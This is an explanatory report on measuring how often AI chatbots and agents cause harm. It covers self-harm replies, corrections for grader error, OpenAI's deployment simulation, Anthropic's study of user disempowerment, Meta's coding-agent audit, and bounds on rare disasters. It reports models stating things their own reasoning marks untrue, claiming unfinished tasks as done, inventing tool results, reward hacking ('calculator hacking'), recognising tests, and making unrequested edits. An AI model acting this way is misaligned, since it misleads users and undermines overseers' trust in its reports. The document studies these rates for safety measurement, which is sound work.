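We can only be as confident in the rate of harm as we are in the weaker of the two estimates used to calculate it, so excellent hospital records don't help much if the number of users is a guess.

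Finally, the analyst compares the trends and places the case in one of four *trajectories*:

| | Harm per exposure rises | Harm per exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Escalating: act urgently | Mitigating: keep monitoring |
| **Exposure falls** | Concentrating: protect those still exposed | Receding: carry on |

"Mitigating" can sound more reassuring than it should. If use triples and the harm rate halves, the trajectory counts as mitigating even though there are 50% more victims.

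Comparing two periods can work even when a database is too incomplete to estimate a rate. If the database misses 95% of cases in both years, both counts are far too low, but the ratio between them is right. The ratio is wrong if the share of missing cases changes, as it can after a famous court case.

The procedure works badly for deliberate harm, because attackers don't report their attempts. Mengesha and colleagues tried it on AI-aided cyberattacks against large financial firms. Recorded data breaches at these firms fell from 117 to 50 between two twelve-month periods, while breaches in the whole financial sector rose by about 40%. Nobody knows how many attacks failed, so Mengesha and colleagues had no denominator and abstained.

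### The self-harm case

The main example is about people who tell a chatbot that they are thinking of suicide or self-harm. The aim is to count how many of these conversations each calendar year, among users in the United States, include the AI system encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them. This count measures misbehaviour by the system. It doesn't estimate how many people the replies hurt or whether chatbots cause self-harm.

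The exposure is based on an estimate in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

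The 0.15% is a weekly figure, so it doesn't show how many people are affected in a year. The yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people are affected every week, to about 8%, if they are different people each week. OpenAI also warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change such low figures. If its software wrongly flagged one in a thousand users who showed no such signs, those errors alone would produce a share of 0.1%. Stanford SPIRALS, a research project on chatbots and mental health, recommends caution about proportions that developers obtain from automated analysis, and asks for manual checks and open methods.

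Mengesha and colleagues built their estimate of the exposure in four steps:

1. They took ChatGPT's worldwide weekly users, from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and filled in missing months.
2. They kept 18% of these, the approximate share of users in the United States.
3. They scaled the result up to all chatbots, using OpenAI's share of web traffic to the main AI platforms. This gave about 34 million American weekly users at the start and 243 million at the end.
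4. They assumed that 0.15% of them have a relevant conversation each week, and added up the weeks.

The result was about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The assumed share of undesired replies was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The drops coincide with the arrival of GPT-5 in August and its update in October. Multiplying each month's conversations by that month's share gave 2.4 million undesired replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

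2024: 2.4 ÷ 4 = 60%

2025: 4 ÷ 12 = 33%

The number of undesired replies rose by two thirds, but the rate fell to 0.56 of its earlier value. (The paper prints the division as 3 ÷ 1.7 = 0.55, with the two numbers in the wrong order.) Exposure rose and harm per exposure fell, so the trajectory is "mitigating".

Incident databases give a very different impression. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries in 2024 and 12 in 2025. The 2024 entries were individual suicides. The 2025 entries were six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three articles about general patterns, one of which covered OpenAI's estimate of how many users have suicidal thoughts. The model estimated the number of conversations behind each entry, so its harm count rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. The OECD monitor had eight matching entries in 2024 and 77 in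 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained in 2024 and three in 2025.

Recorded harm grew threefold, sixfold, almost tenfold or at least five-thousandfold, depending on what one counts, while estimated exposure tripled. The paper treats the database counts as a lower bound on harm and notes that they at least point in the same direction as its estimate. But its own procedure is to abstain if either period has fewer than three matches, and the AI Incident Database had only two for 2024.

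### What the 58.6% means

Mengesha and colleagues put a weight of 58.6% on "mitigating", 31.6% on "unclassifiable" and 9.8% on "escalating". To get these weights, they allowed for errors in all four estimates. They judged that each harm figure could be wrong by a factor of two (the 2.4 million could be anything from 1.2 to 4.8 million) and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5. They then used a computer to draw many random sets of four numbers from these ranges and classify each set.

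With these inputs, the rate falls in about 82% of the draws, rises in about 14% and hardly changes in the rest. As a precaution, the method then subtracts the 14% from the 82% and counts only the remaining 68% as classifiable, divided between "mitigating" and "escalating" in the same proportion as before. The rest is labelled "unclassifiable". The 58.6% is therefore lower than the model's own probability that the rate fell, which is about 82%.

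The factors of two and 1.5 are rough judgements, and the result depends heavily on them. If the harm figures could be wrong by a factor of three, the weight on "mitigating" drops to about 39%, and "unclassifiable" becomes the most likely outcome at about 49%.

The calculation also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers calculated harm from exposure. If they overestimated the number of American users in 2025, harm and exposure for that year are too high by the same factor, and the error cancels when harm is divided by exposure. Only the error in the assumed shares of undesired replies remains.

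### Does the fall in the rate hold up?

Multiplying the conversations by a share of undesired replies and then dividing by the conversations gives back the share. The 60% for 2024 is simply the assumption for 2024. The 33% is an average of the three assumed shares for 2025, weighted by use. Since the number of users grew steadily, roughly 44% of the year's conversations took place from January to July, 20% in August and September, and 36% from October:

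0.44 × 60% + 0.20 × 20% + 0.36 × 8% = 33%

The assumed rate was not close to 33% in any month. The entire fall comes from the two drops in August and October, and both come from OpenAI's scores for its own models on test conversations.

OpenAI deliberately chose examples for these tests that were likely to provoke bad replies. The updated GPT-5 gave the desired reply in 91% of the self-harm tests, and the earlier GPT-5 did so in 77%. OpenAI states that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", meaning real users' conversations. The estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million undesired replies are therefore probably far too high. If the real share of undesired replies was 2% in 2024 and fell by the same proportion as in the tests, there were 80,000 in 2024 and about 133,000 in 2025.

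The trend could still be right if real conversations improved as much as the tests did. There is some evidence that they did for the October update. OpenAI estimates that undesired replies about self-harm fell by 65% in real use as it introduced the update and other safeguards, which is close to the assumed 60% drop (from 20% to 8%). OpenAI doesn't give the rate before or after, and no outsider has confirmed the estimate.

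The evidence for the total improvement since GPT-4o, ChatGPT's earlier default model, is weaker. In the automated tests, undesired replies fell from 60% to 8%, a reduction of 87%. Mental health experts who compared the two models' replies to difficult self-harm conversations found only 52% fewer undesired replies from the updated GPT-5. The experts may have seen different conversations from those in the automated tests, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

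The calculation also assumes that every other developer's chatbot was as bad as ChatGPT and improved on the same dates. Anthropic's scores give this assumption little support. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of longer test conversations. Its share of undesired replies is therefore 1.4% or 14%, depending on the test. The older Opus 4.1 scored 97.2% and 56%. Claude's improvement supports the direction of the trend, but it started from a different level and followed a different schedule. Anthropic's post doesn't give the share of users or conversations that involve self-harm, and Mengesha and colleagues found that Google had not released these figures for Gemini as of May 2026.

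Independent tests that give several chatbots the same simulated users also find differences in safety. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), the rate of high-intensity harm was 8–12% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 10–23% for GPT-5.5. Researchers in New York and London tested five models from four developers with a simulated user who showed signs of delusion, and 404 Media reports that the models differed in safety.

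We can see how much these doubts matter by changing the assumptions. We could assume that a third of the relevant conversations from August 2025 took place on rival chatbots that didn't improve at all, or that ChatGPT improved only by the experts' 52%, and only from October.

| Assumption | Rate in 2025 | Undesired replies in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 33% | 4.0 million |
| Rivals don't improve | 42% | 5.1 million |
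| ChatGPT improves by 52%, from October | 49% | 5.9 million |
| Both | 53% | 6.3 million |

The rate is below the 2024 figure of 60% in every row because every row assumes that some chatbots improved and none got worse. If users had moved to longer conversations, in which earlier models handled these subjects less well, the real rate could have risen without this method detecting it. The case therefore suggests only that, if OpenAI's improvement in tests carried over to real use, undesired replies probably became less common per conversation but more numerous overall.

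The results for Ash are another reason to be cautious about estimating real failure rates from test scores. Stamatis and colleagues found failure rates of 0.4% to 11.27% on published test questions about suicide and self-harm, far above the rate in real conversations. Part of the gap is due to safeguards that were on for real users but off in the tests. The same applies to large chatbots, whose developers add warnings, filters and helpline banners around the model.

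Newer figures from OpenAI don't settle the question. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives more than 900 million weekly users but no new share of users with suicidal thoughts. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%". That could describe a rise from 40% to 60%, which would remove a third of the failures, or a rise from 60% to 90%, which would remove three quarters of them.

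Outside researchers have begun to make their tests more like real use. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their users' chats for patterns and gave the patterns, but not the conversations, to the research group Transluce, which used them to build more realistic simulated users. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), the resulting tests suggest that chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk. This is better evidence of the trend's direction than one company's scores, but tests with simulated users still can't measure how often real users get bad replies.

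### Comparing developers fairly

Even perfect counts of harms and conversations can produce an unfair comparison if people use two products for different things. Suppose most of developer A's users want help with programming, while most of developer B's users want to talk about their lives.

| | Share of A's chats | A's harms per 100,000 | Share of B's chats | B's harms per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
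| Coding | 90% | 1 | 30% | 0.8 |
| Personal | 10% | 20 | 70% | 16 |

The overall rates are:

A: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 harms per 100,000 chats

B: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 16 = 11.4 harms per 100,000 chats

B looks almost four times as dangerous as A overall, yet it is safer for both coding and personal chats. Its overall rate is higher only because a larger share of its users bring problems that can lead to harm. Statisticians call this kind of reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

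The remedy is to calculate what each developer's rate would be if both had the same mix of uses. With half of each kind:

A: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 10.5

B: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 16 = 8.4

B's rate is now 20% lower than A's, and would be with any other shared mix, because B's rate is 20% lower in both kinds of chat. In real results, the same chatbot may not be safer in both. If B caused 3 harms per 100,000 coding chats instead of 0.8, it would still be safer than A with an equal mix (9.5 against 10.5) but more dangerous with A's own mix (4.3 against 2.9). A would then be the better choice for a software company, and B for a counselling service.

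The same adjustment matters when we compare one product with its own past. If ChatGPT's users started asking less about homework and more about personal troubles, its overall harm rate would rise even if the model stayed the same.

The adjustment works only as well as the categories group similar uses and users. "Personal chats" could mean adults discussing a move to another city on one product and lonely teenagers on another. Mengesha and colleagues note that most well-known suicide cases involving chatbots concern teenagers, and that chatbots that play characters are popular with them. A fair comparison would therefore need harm rates by age as well as by type of use, and the developers would have to define both the same way.

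## How often do AI systems misbehave in ordinary use?

Developers don't have to wait for complaints to learn how often their systems misbehave. They can look in their *production traffic*, the conversations and tasks of real users. Nobody can read millions of chats, so a sound measurement takes five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of conversations or of single replies.
2. Remove names, account details and anything else that could identify a user.
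3. Have a *grader*, usually a language model with written instructions, label each item as containing a given misbehaviour or not.
4. Correct the result for the grader's errors.
5. Report the rate with its uncertainty.

The sample has to be random because any other choice changes the measured rate. Conversations that users rated or complained about are unusual, and so are prompts that testers picked because they are difficult.

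### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that a million conversations contain 100 cases of some misbehaviour. The grader catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations:

real cases flagged: 0.9 × 100 = 90

false alarms: 0.001 × 999,900 ≈ 1,000

Only 90 of the 1,090 flagged conversations, or 8%, are real cases, even though the grader correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless conversations. A developer that relied on the raw count of flagged conversations would report a rate almost eleven times the true one.

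If we know how often the grader errs, we can work backwards. The flagged share consists of real cases and false alarms:

flagged share = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With the numbers above, that is

(0.00109 − 0.001) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.0001, or 100 per million

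The formula is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the developer estimated the rate at 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the result would be 211 cases per million, and at 0.11% it would be negative. To tell 0.09% from 0.1% with any confidence, people would have to check nearly 400,000 harmless conversations by hand.

It is much cheaper to have people read only the flagged conversations and work out the grader's *precision*, the share of its alarms that are real:

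true rate = flagged share × precision ÷ catch rate = 0.00109 × 8.26% ÷ 0.9 = 100 per million

The catch rate is still hard to measure, because the ten missed cases are among 998,910 unflagged conversations. A developer can test the grader on known examples, but those may be easier to spot than the cases it misses.

False alarms also widen the uncertainty. With a perfect grader, 100 cases in a million conversations would give a 95% interval of roughly 80 to 120. If the developer has to subtract the expected false alarms, the interval widens to about 28 to 172, even when the developer knows both of the grader's error rates exactly. If people read all 1,090 flagged conversations, the interval narrows to about 79 to 121.

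### Replaying old conversations with a new model

By the time a developer measures a rate in production, users have already met the misbehaviour. OpenAI has tried to forecast these rates before release with a method it calls *deployment simulation*. It announced the method in June 2026 in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the full results. The method works like this:

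1. The researchers sample recent conversations with the old model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Graders count the known kinds, and the resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the two sets of rates.

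One study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. Eleven concern harmful content, such as help with violence, and nine concern what OpenAI calls misalignment, such as inventing the result of a search. About 700,000 of the conversations were with GPT-5.4, and the rest were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

All of these conversations were with "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. The researchers left out Temporary Chats, conversations with an attached file, and all use of the API and the coding agent Codex. They also left out OpenAI's employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Some of these gaps could matter a lot. For example, people may well choose a Temporary Chat for the subjects they find most embarrassing.

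The pharmacy's assistant would also be missing because it reaches its model through the API, so ChatGPT's rates may not apply to it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, imagine two medical assistants built on the same model. One answers a question about a drug interaction directly, while the other must first ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies. They also tested three real models with different instructions. An instruction to help users check the answers raised one model's score to the maximum but made no difference to another's.

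These are some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating something as true that the model's own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished a task without doing so | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
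| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The most common kind of misbehavior occurred in about one reply in 310, and unsafe help with self-harm in about one in 27,000, or 3.7 per 100,000. These rates are not corrected for the graders' false alarms. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier reports, but even a very good grader can produce misleading results when the behavior is this rare. If the self-harm grader wrongly flagged two in every 100,000 harmless replies, more than half of the replies it flagged would be false alarms.

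The numbers of cases are also small. A rate of 3.7 per 100,000 means about 26 of the 700,000 replies, so given chance variation, the underlying rate could be anywhere between about 2.4 and 5.4. GPT-5.2's rate comes from only about ten cases. The apparent improvement from 5.1 to 3.7 may be entirely due to chance.

### How good were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods, including OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, a collection of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. It covers nine of the 20 categories. The researchers examined 13 cases in which a category's real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction of the change right in 12 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

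Three of the older test's six misses were ties, because it produced no extremist content from any of the models and so couldn't predict a change. Only the simulation was right in five cases, and the older test was never the only one that was right. Including the small changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older test in 16. This is decent evidence that the simulation is better at predicting the direction of a change, but all of it comes from three launches by one company.

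The other alternative to the simulation is to assume that each rate will be the same as last time, which takes no work. The simulation didn't do better than this assumption overall. For GPT-5.4, it was closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

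Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. This would be more useful if a developer knew before release which rates would change.

According to OpenAI, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so when the forecast was 15 per 100,000, the actual rate might be 10. When the rate at which GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results tripled, the forecast was almost exactly right.

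The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for information. This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, meaning that a model earns reward in training without doing the task as intended. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast was an 85% drop from GPT-5.2's rate, which instead more than tripled.

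To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so that users' new questions couldn't explain any large errors that remained. Most of the largest errors remained, which points to differences between the simulation and the real service. The researchers suspect that their software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed that. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without such differences.

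Using the same grader for the forecasts and the real traffic makes the forecasts look somewhat more accurate than they are, because the grader's false alarms are counted in both. Suppose the forecast contains one real case per 100,000 replies, the real traffic contains four, and the grader adds three false alarms to each. The published figures would then be 4 and 7, so the forecast would seem to be off by a factor of 1.75 instead of 4.

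OpenAI's researchers registered these forecasts on 20 April 2026, after GPT-5.4's release but a day before they first looked at the results. They had registered an earlier set on 6 March, before the model came out, but improved the simulation after the release. The March forecasts beat neither rival by a statistically significant margin. The paper reports all of this, along with two mistakes that the researchers found later, including a mistyped rate that had made the simulation look better than it was.

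Even a perfect forecast of one misbehavior rate per category would not fully describe a model, because the rate changes from week to week. In the median category, it varied more between weeks with the same model than between one model and the next. OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain part of that variation. A developer that compares a good week of a new model with a bad week of the old one can easily mistake weekly variation for an improvement.

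### Misbehaviour that nobody has listed

Graders find only the kinds of misalignment their instructions describe, so the researchers also ran an automated audit to look for new kinds. They predicted that no new kind would occur at a rate of about 0.003% or more in ChatGPT's real traffic with GPT-5.4, and the audit found none.

The threshold follows from the sample size. The researchers assumed that the audit would find any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. A misbehaviour with a rate of 0.00286% would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 replies, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers chose 0.5% so that the total risk of missing any of up to ten new kinds would stay below 5%.

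The weak point is the assumption that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times. Only one case supports it. When the researchers ran the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1, they found calculator hacking, so the audit would have caught it before release. But calculator hacking was easy to find because it was the most frequent misaligned behaviour they measured in GPT-5.1.

A rate of 0.00286% is one reply in 35,000. On a service that gives a billion replies a day, a new kind of misbehaviour just below that threshold could occur about 28,000 times a day. For kinds already on the list, OpenAI puts the limit of its method at about one in 200,000 messages, so the method can't measure disasters rarer than that.

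### Models that recognise a test

Simulation has another advantage over ordinary tests. A model that behaves well because it has worked out that it is in a test may not behave as well in real use. Williams and colleagues measured this *test awareness* in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model guess whether a conversation came from a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for statements that it was in an alignment test and for any reasoning about how someone might check or grade it.

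| Measure | Real use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy takes the conversation for a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning mentions a test of alignment | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The reasoning concerns checks or grading | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

The simulated conversations were much closer to real use. The separate copy classified 5.1% of them as tests, and the other two rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic.

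The near-100% figure is less alarming than it sounds. The tests included mathematics competitions and programming exercises, and the copy usually recognised tests by obvious signs that a person would also notice, such as exam-style questions. Recognising a mathematics exam needn't change the answer. The model's reasoning about being tested is more worrying in alignment tests, because they check for things like deception and the reasoning influenced its decisions there more often than in the simulation. This comparison did not include Challenging Prompts, so test awareness doesn't explain why its forecasts were worse.

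### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI can replay its users' private conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting their conversations be published. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote new final replies for 100,000 of these chats.

Estimates based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on OpenAI's recent data. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So an outsider can get a rough idea of which problems are common, but would often pick the wrong model as the safer one.

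Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought. Without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although that difference could be due to chance. WildChat may also work better for OpenAI's models than for others, because its users were talking to older OpenAI models. It also lacks long tasks that require many tools, because people weren't giving chatbots such tasks in 2023.

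### What a conversation can do to the user

OpenAI's categories mostly describe faults in a single reply. A series of replies that each look acceptable can also harm someone over a long conversation. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for such patterns in 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer service from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

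They consider people *disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements aren't truly their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely shows this directly, so the researchers measured the *potential* for it:

- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could give the user false beliefs. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's belief in a government plot.
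- **Value judgement distortion:** the user leaves moral judgements to Claude. In a severe case, the user does so systematically.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner. In a severe case, this extends to many areas of life.

To protect privacy, the researchers used Clio, an Anthropic system in which language models read the conversations and people see only totals and group summaries. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 on scales from "none" to "severe". Software grouped similar cases, and a model described each group without quoting anyone at length.

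Anthropic gives these rates for severe potential:

| Type | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 6,000 |

Because of the privacy method, the researchers couldn't open the flagged conversations to check how many had been flagged correctly. They tested the grader on other conversations, which users had shared with Anthropic by pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. One person rated 50 of them on seven scales, covering the three types of potential and four risk factors, such as emotional attachment to Claude. Claude's rating matched the person's exactly in 74% of the 350 comparisons and was at most one level off in 96%.

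Grading errors of just one level can distort the count of rare, severe cases. Moderate reality distortion occurred in about 1 in 245 conversations, more than five times as often as the severe kind. If the grader wrongly raised one in ten moderate cases to "severe", those mistakes would account for more than half of the severe total. The first filter, by contrast, makes the count too low. In a test, it threw out about 12% of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating. Correcting for that would raise the severe rate from 1 in 1,300 to about 1 in 1,150. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

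About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Software conversations made up about 40% of the total, which kept the overall rate low.

The graders also looked for signs that potential distortion had actually occurred, such as a user regretting having sent a message Claude wrote. They found such signs for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and for action distortion in 0.018%. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets sending a message has no reason to tell Claude. But the researchers had checked these particular graders on only a handful of examples.

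These results can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, because OpenAI counted single replies and Anthropic counted whole conversations. GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 replies, while Claude's rate of severe reality distortion was about 77 per 100,000 conversations. Anthropic's category is also broader, since it covers invented facts and overconfident claims about what other people are thinking, so the difference in rates doesn't mean Claude is 15 times worse.

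### Harms that users like

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The share fell well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values on Claude's advice, but users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave better ratings than average.

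Complaints are an unreliable measure of how often AI systems misbehave, because people complain about harms they recognise, and someone whose false belief a chatbot has just confirmed feels understood. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot to confirm an unfounded suspicion that their partner is cheating. One version agrees with all of them, and ten later realise they were misled and complain. Another version urges caution, and 100 annoyed users complain. The first version gets a tenth as many complaints, even though it misled all 1,000 people.

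Under-reporting is probably worst when a chatbot tells people what they want to hear, so complaints could fall while the harm grows. Users did complain about the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but its flattery was unusually crude.

The ratings are limited too, because users rate few conversations, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. They are also poor evidence of a trend. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may be because Claude became worse or because users became more willing to discuss personal problems. The share could also rise if newer models make fewer plain mistakes, since fewer people would then submit ratings to report them and personal conversations would make up more of those rated.

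Developers may also train their models on what users prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's *preference models*, which score replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring replies barely changed the share that were disempowering. The preference model was thus less biased than the raw ratings, but it did little to discourage disempowering replies.

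### Agents at work

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. If a new agent replayed old tasks on live systems, it could delete files the developer wants to protect. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses.

They tried this with about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to Codex. To make the responses realistic, they gave the second model the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra material, it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time.

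According to OpenAI, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The comparison with real traffic covered only GPT-5.4, so it doesn't show whether that prediction was correct. Employees of an AI company may also use agents quite differently from the public.

Meta has measured real agent tasks, also from its own staff. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, ran graders on about 42,800 tasks that Meta's developers had given to a coding agent over five weeks. The graders flagged 29.2% of them:

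| Misbehaviour | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Not following instructions | 16.0% |
| Repeated errors in using tools | 14.0% |
| Changes that nobody asked for | 6.6% |
| Going round in circles | 5.2% |

The shares add up to more than 29.2% because some tasks had several faults. Most of the faults are failures to do the job rather than dangers to anyone. The unrequested changes are the closest to a safety problem, since an agent that edits unrelated files could damage them.

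The researchers required their graders to have a precision of at least 80%, so up to a fifth of the flagged cases may be false alarms. To estimate the true rate, we would also need to know what share of the real cases the graders caught. At 80% precision, about 33% of tasks would have a fault if the graders caught 70% of the real cases, and about 25% if they caught 95%.

The 29% rate is roughly a hundred times that of the most common misbehaviour in ChatGPT's replies. Much of the gap is there because the 29% is per task, not per reply, and is based on a broader definition of misbehaviour. An agent with a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step would make at least one in about 30% of 35-step tasks.

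Newer or larger models didn't do better on every measure. Nanda and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models in Meta's tool. Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions in 13.2% of tasks, against 18.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but got stuck in loops more often (3.6% against 2.2%). Meta then tested a monitor that watches the agent and sends it advice when something goes wrong. During a 15-day trial on half the traffic, tool errors fell and engineers had to step in less often. An agent's record therefore depends on the software around the model as well as on the model.

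Meta ran this study, but the comparison covers Anthropic's models, not Meta's public assistant. The OpenAI and Anthropic studies don't cover that assistant, Google's Gemini app or xAI's Grok either. Meta, Google and xAI could produce comparable figures, because Sharma and colleagues have published their grading instructions and anyone can download WildChat. Williams and colleagues have asked other developers to test how well public chats predict their models' behaviour in real use. Outsiders can run the WildChat half of that test, but only the developers have the rates from real use to compare the results with.

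## What can a clean record show about rare disasters?

Almost every rate that OpenAI and Anthropic published describes something their graders found at least a few times. The disasters that worry people most may never have happened, so there is no rate to publish. Their absence is evidence of safety, and its strength depends on how many conversations reviewers examined, whether they would have noticed a disaster, and how similar the conversations were.

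### The rule of three

Suppose that a certain disaster occurs in a share p of conversations, each independent of the others. One conversation passes without it with probability 1 − p, so n conversations all pass without it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The *upper bound* is the highest rate still compatible with the data at 95% confidence. For a clean sample, that is the rate at which so much luck would have a probability of only 5%:

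(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is almost exactly e⁻ⁿᵖ, so

np = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, or p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

OpenAI's study of ChatGPT covered about 1.3 million conversations. They contained plenty of misbehaviour, but suppose they had contained no case of one particular disaster. The upper bound on its rate would be

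3 ÷ 1,300,000 = 2.3 per million

If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users each had ten conversations a week (an assumed number), they would have 12 billion conversations in total. At a rate of 2.3 disasters per million conversations, that would mean about 28,000 disasters a week. The true number could also be zero. We can rule out 28,000 explosions a week because they would be in the news, but the sample alone can't rule them out.

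Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, and note that a simulation of one million would probably miss it. The probability that it appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 = 9.5%

So there would be a 90% chance that the sample contained no examples of the failure, even though ChatGPT's users would encounter it 1,200 times a week. OpenAI would need a sample of 30 million to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

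Examining more conversations without finding a disaster lowers the upper bound on the rate, but the upper bound on the expected number of disasters over the same amount of future use is always three. Suppose that chatbots have caused no disaster of some kind in four years, and that nobody could have overlooked one. That record is still compatible with an average of up to three in the next four years, or six if people use chatbots twice as much. This bound is reassuring for an accident that injures one person, but not for one that kills a million.

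### Disasters that nobody notices

The rule of three assumes that somebody notices every event. If people notice only a share s of them, a clean record limits the expected number of *noticed* events to three, so the bound on the true number is

3 ÷ s

The bound is 6 if people notice half of the events, 50 if they notice 6%, and 300 if they notice 1%. In the review by Hazell and Shakir, the median share of drug side effects that reached the authorities was 6%.

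A harm counts as noticed here only if someone traced it to an AI system. If chatbots slowly made millions of people more credulous, s could be close to zero, making the bound so high that a clean record is useless. We also can't estimate s from a clean record, because it has no noticed cases to compare with the unnoticed ones.

### Conversations that share a cause

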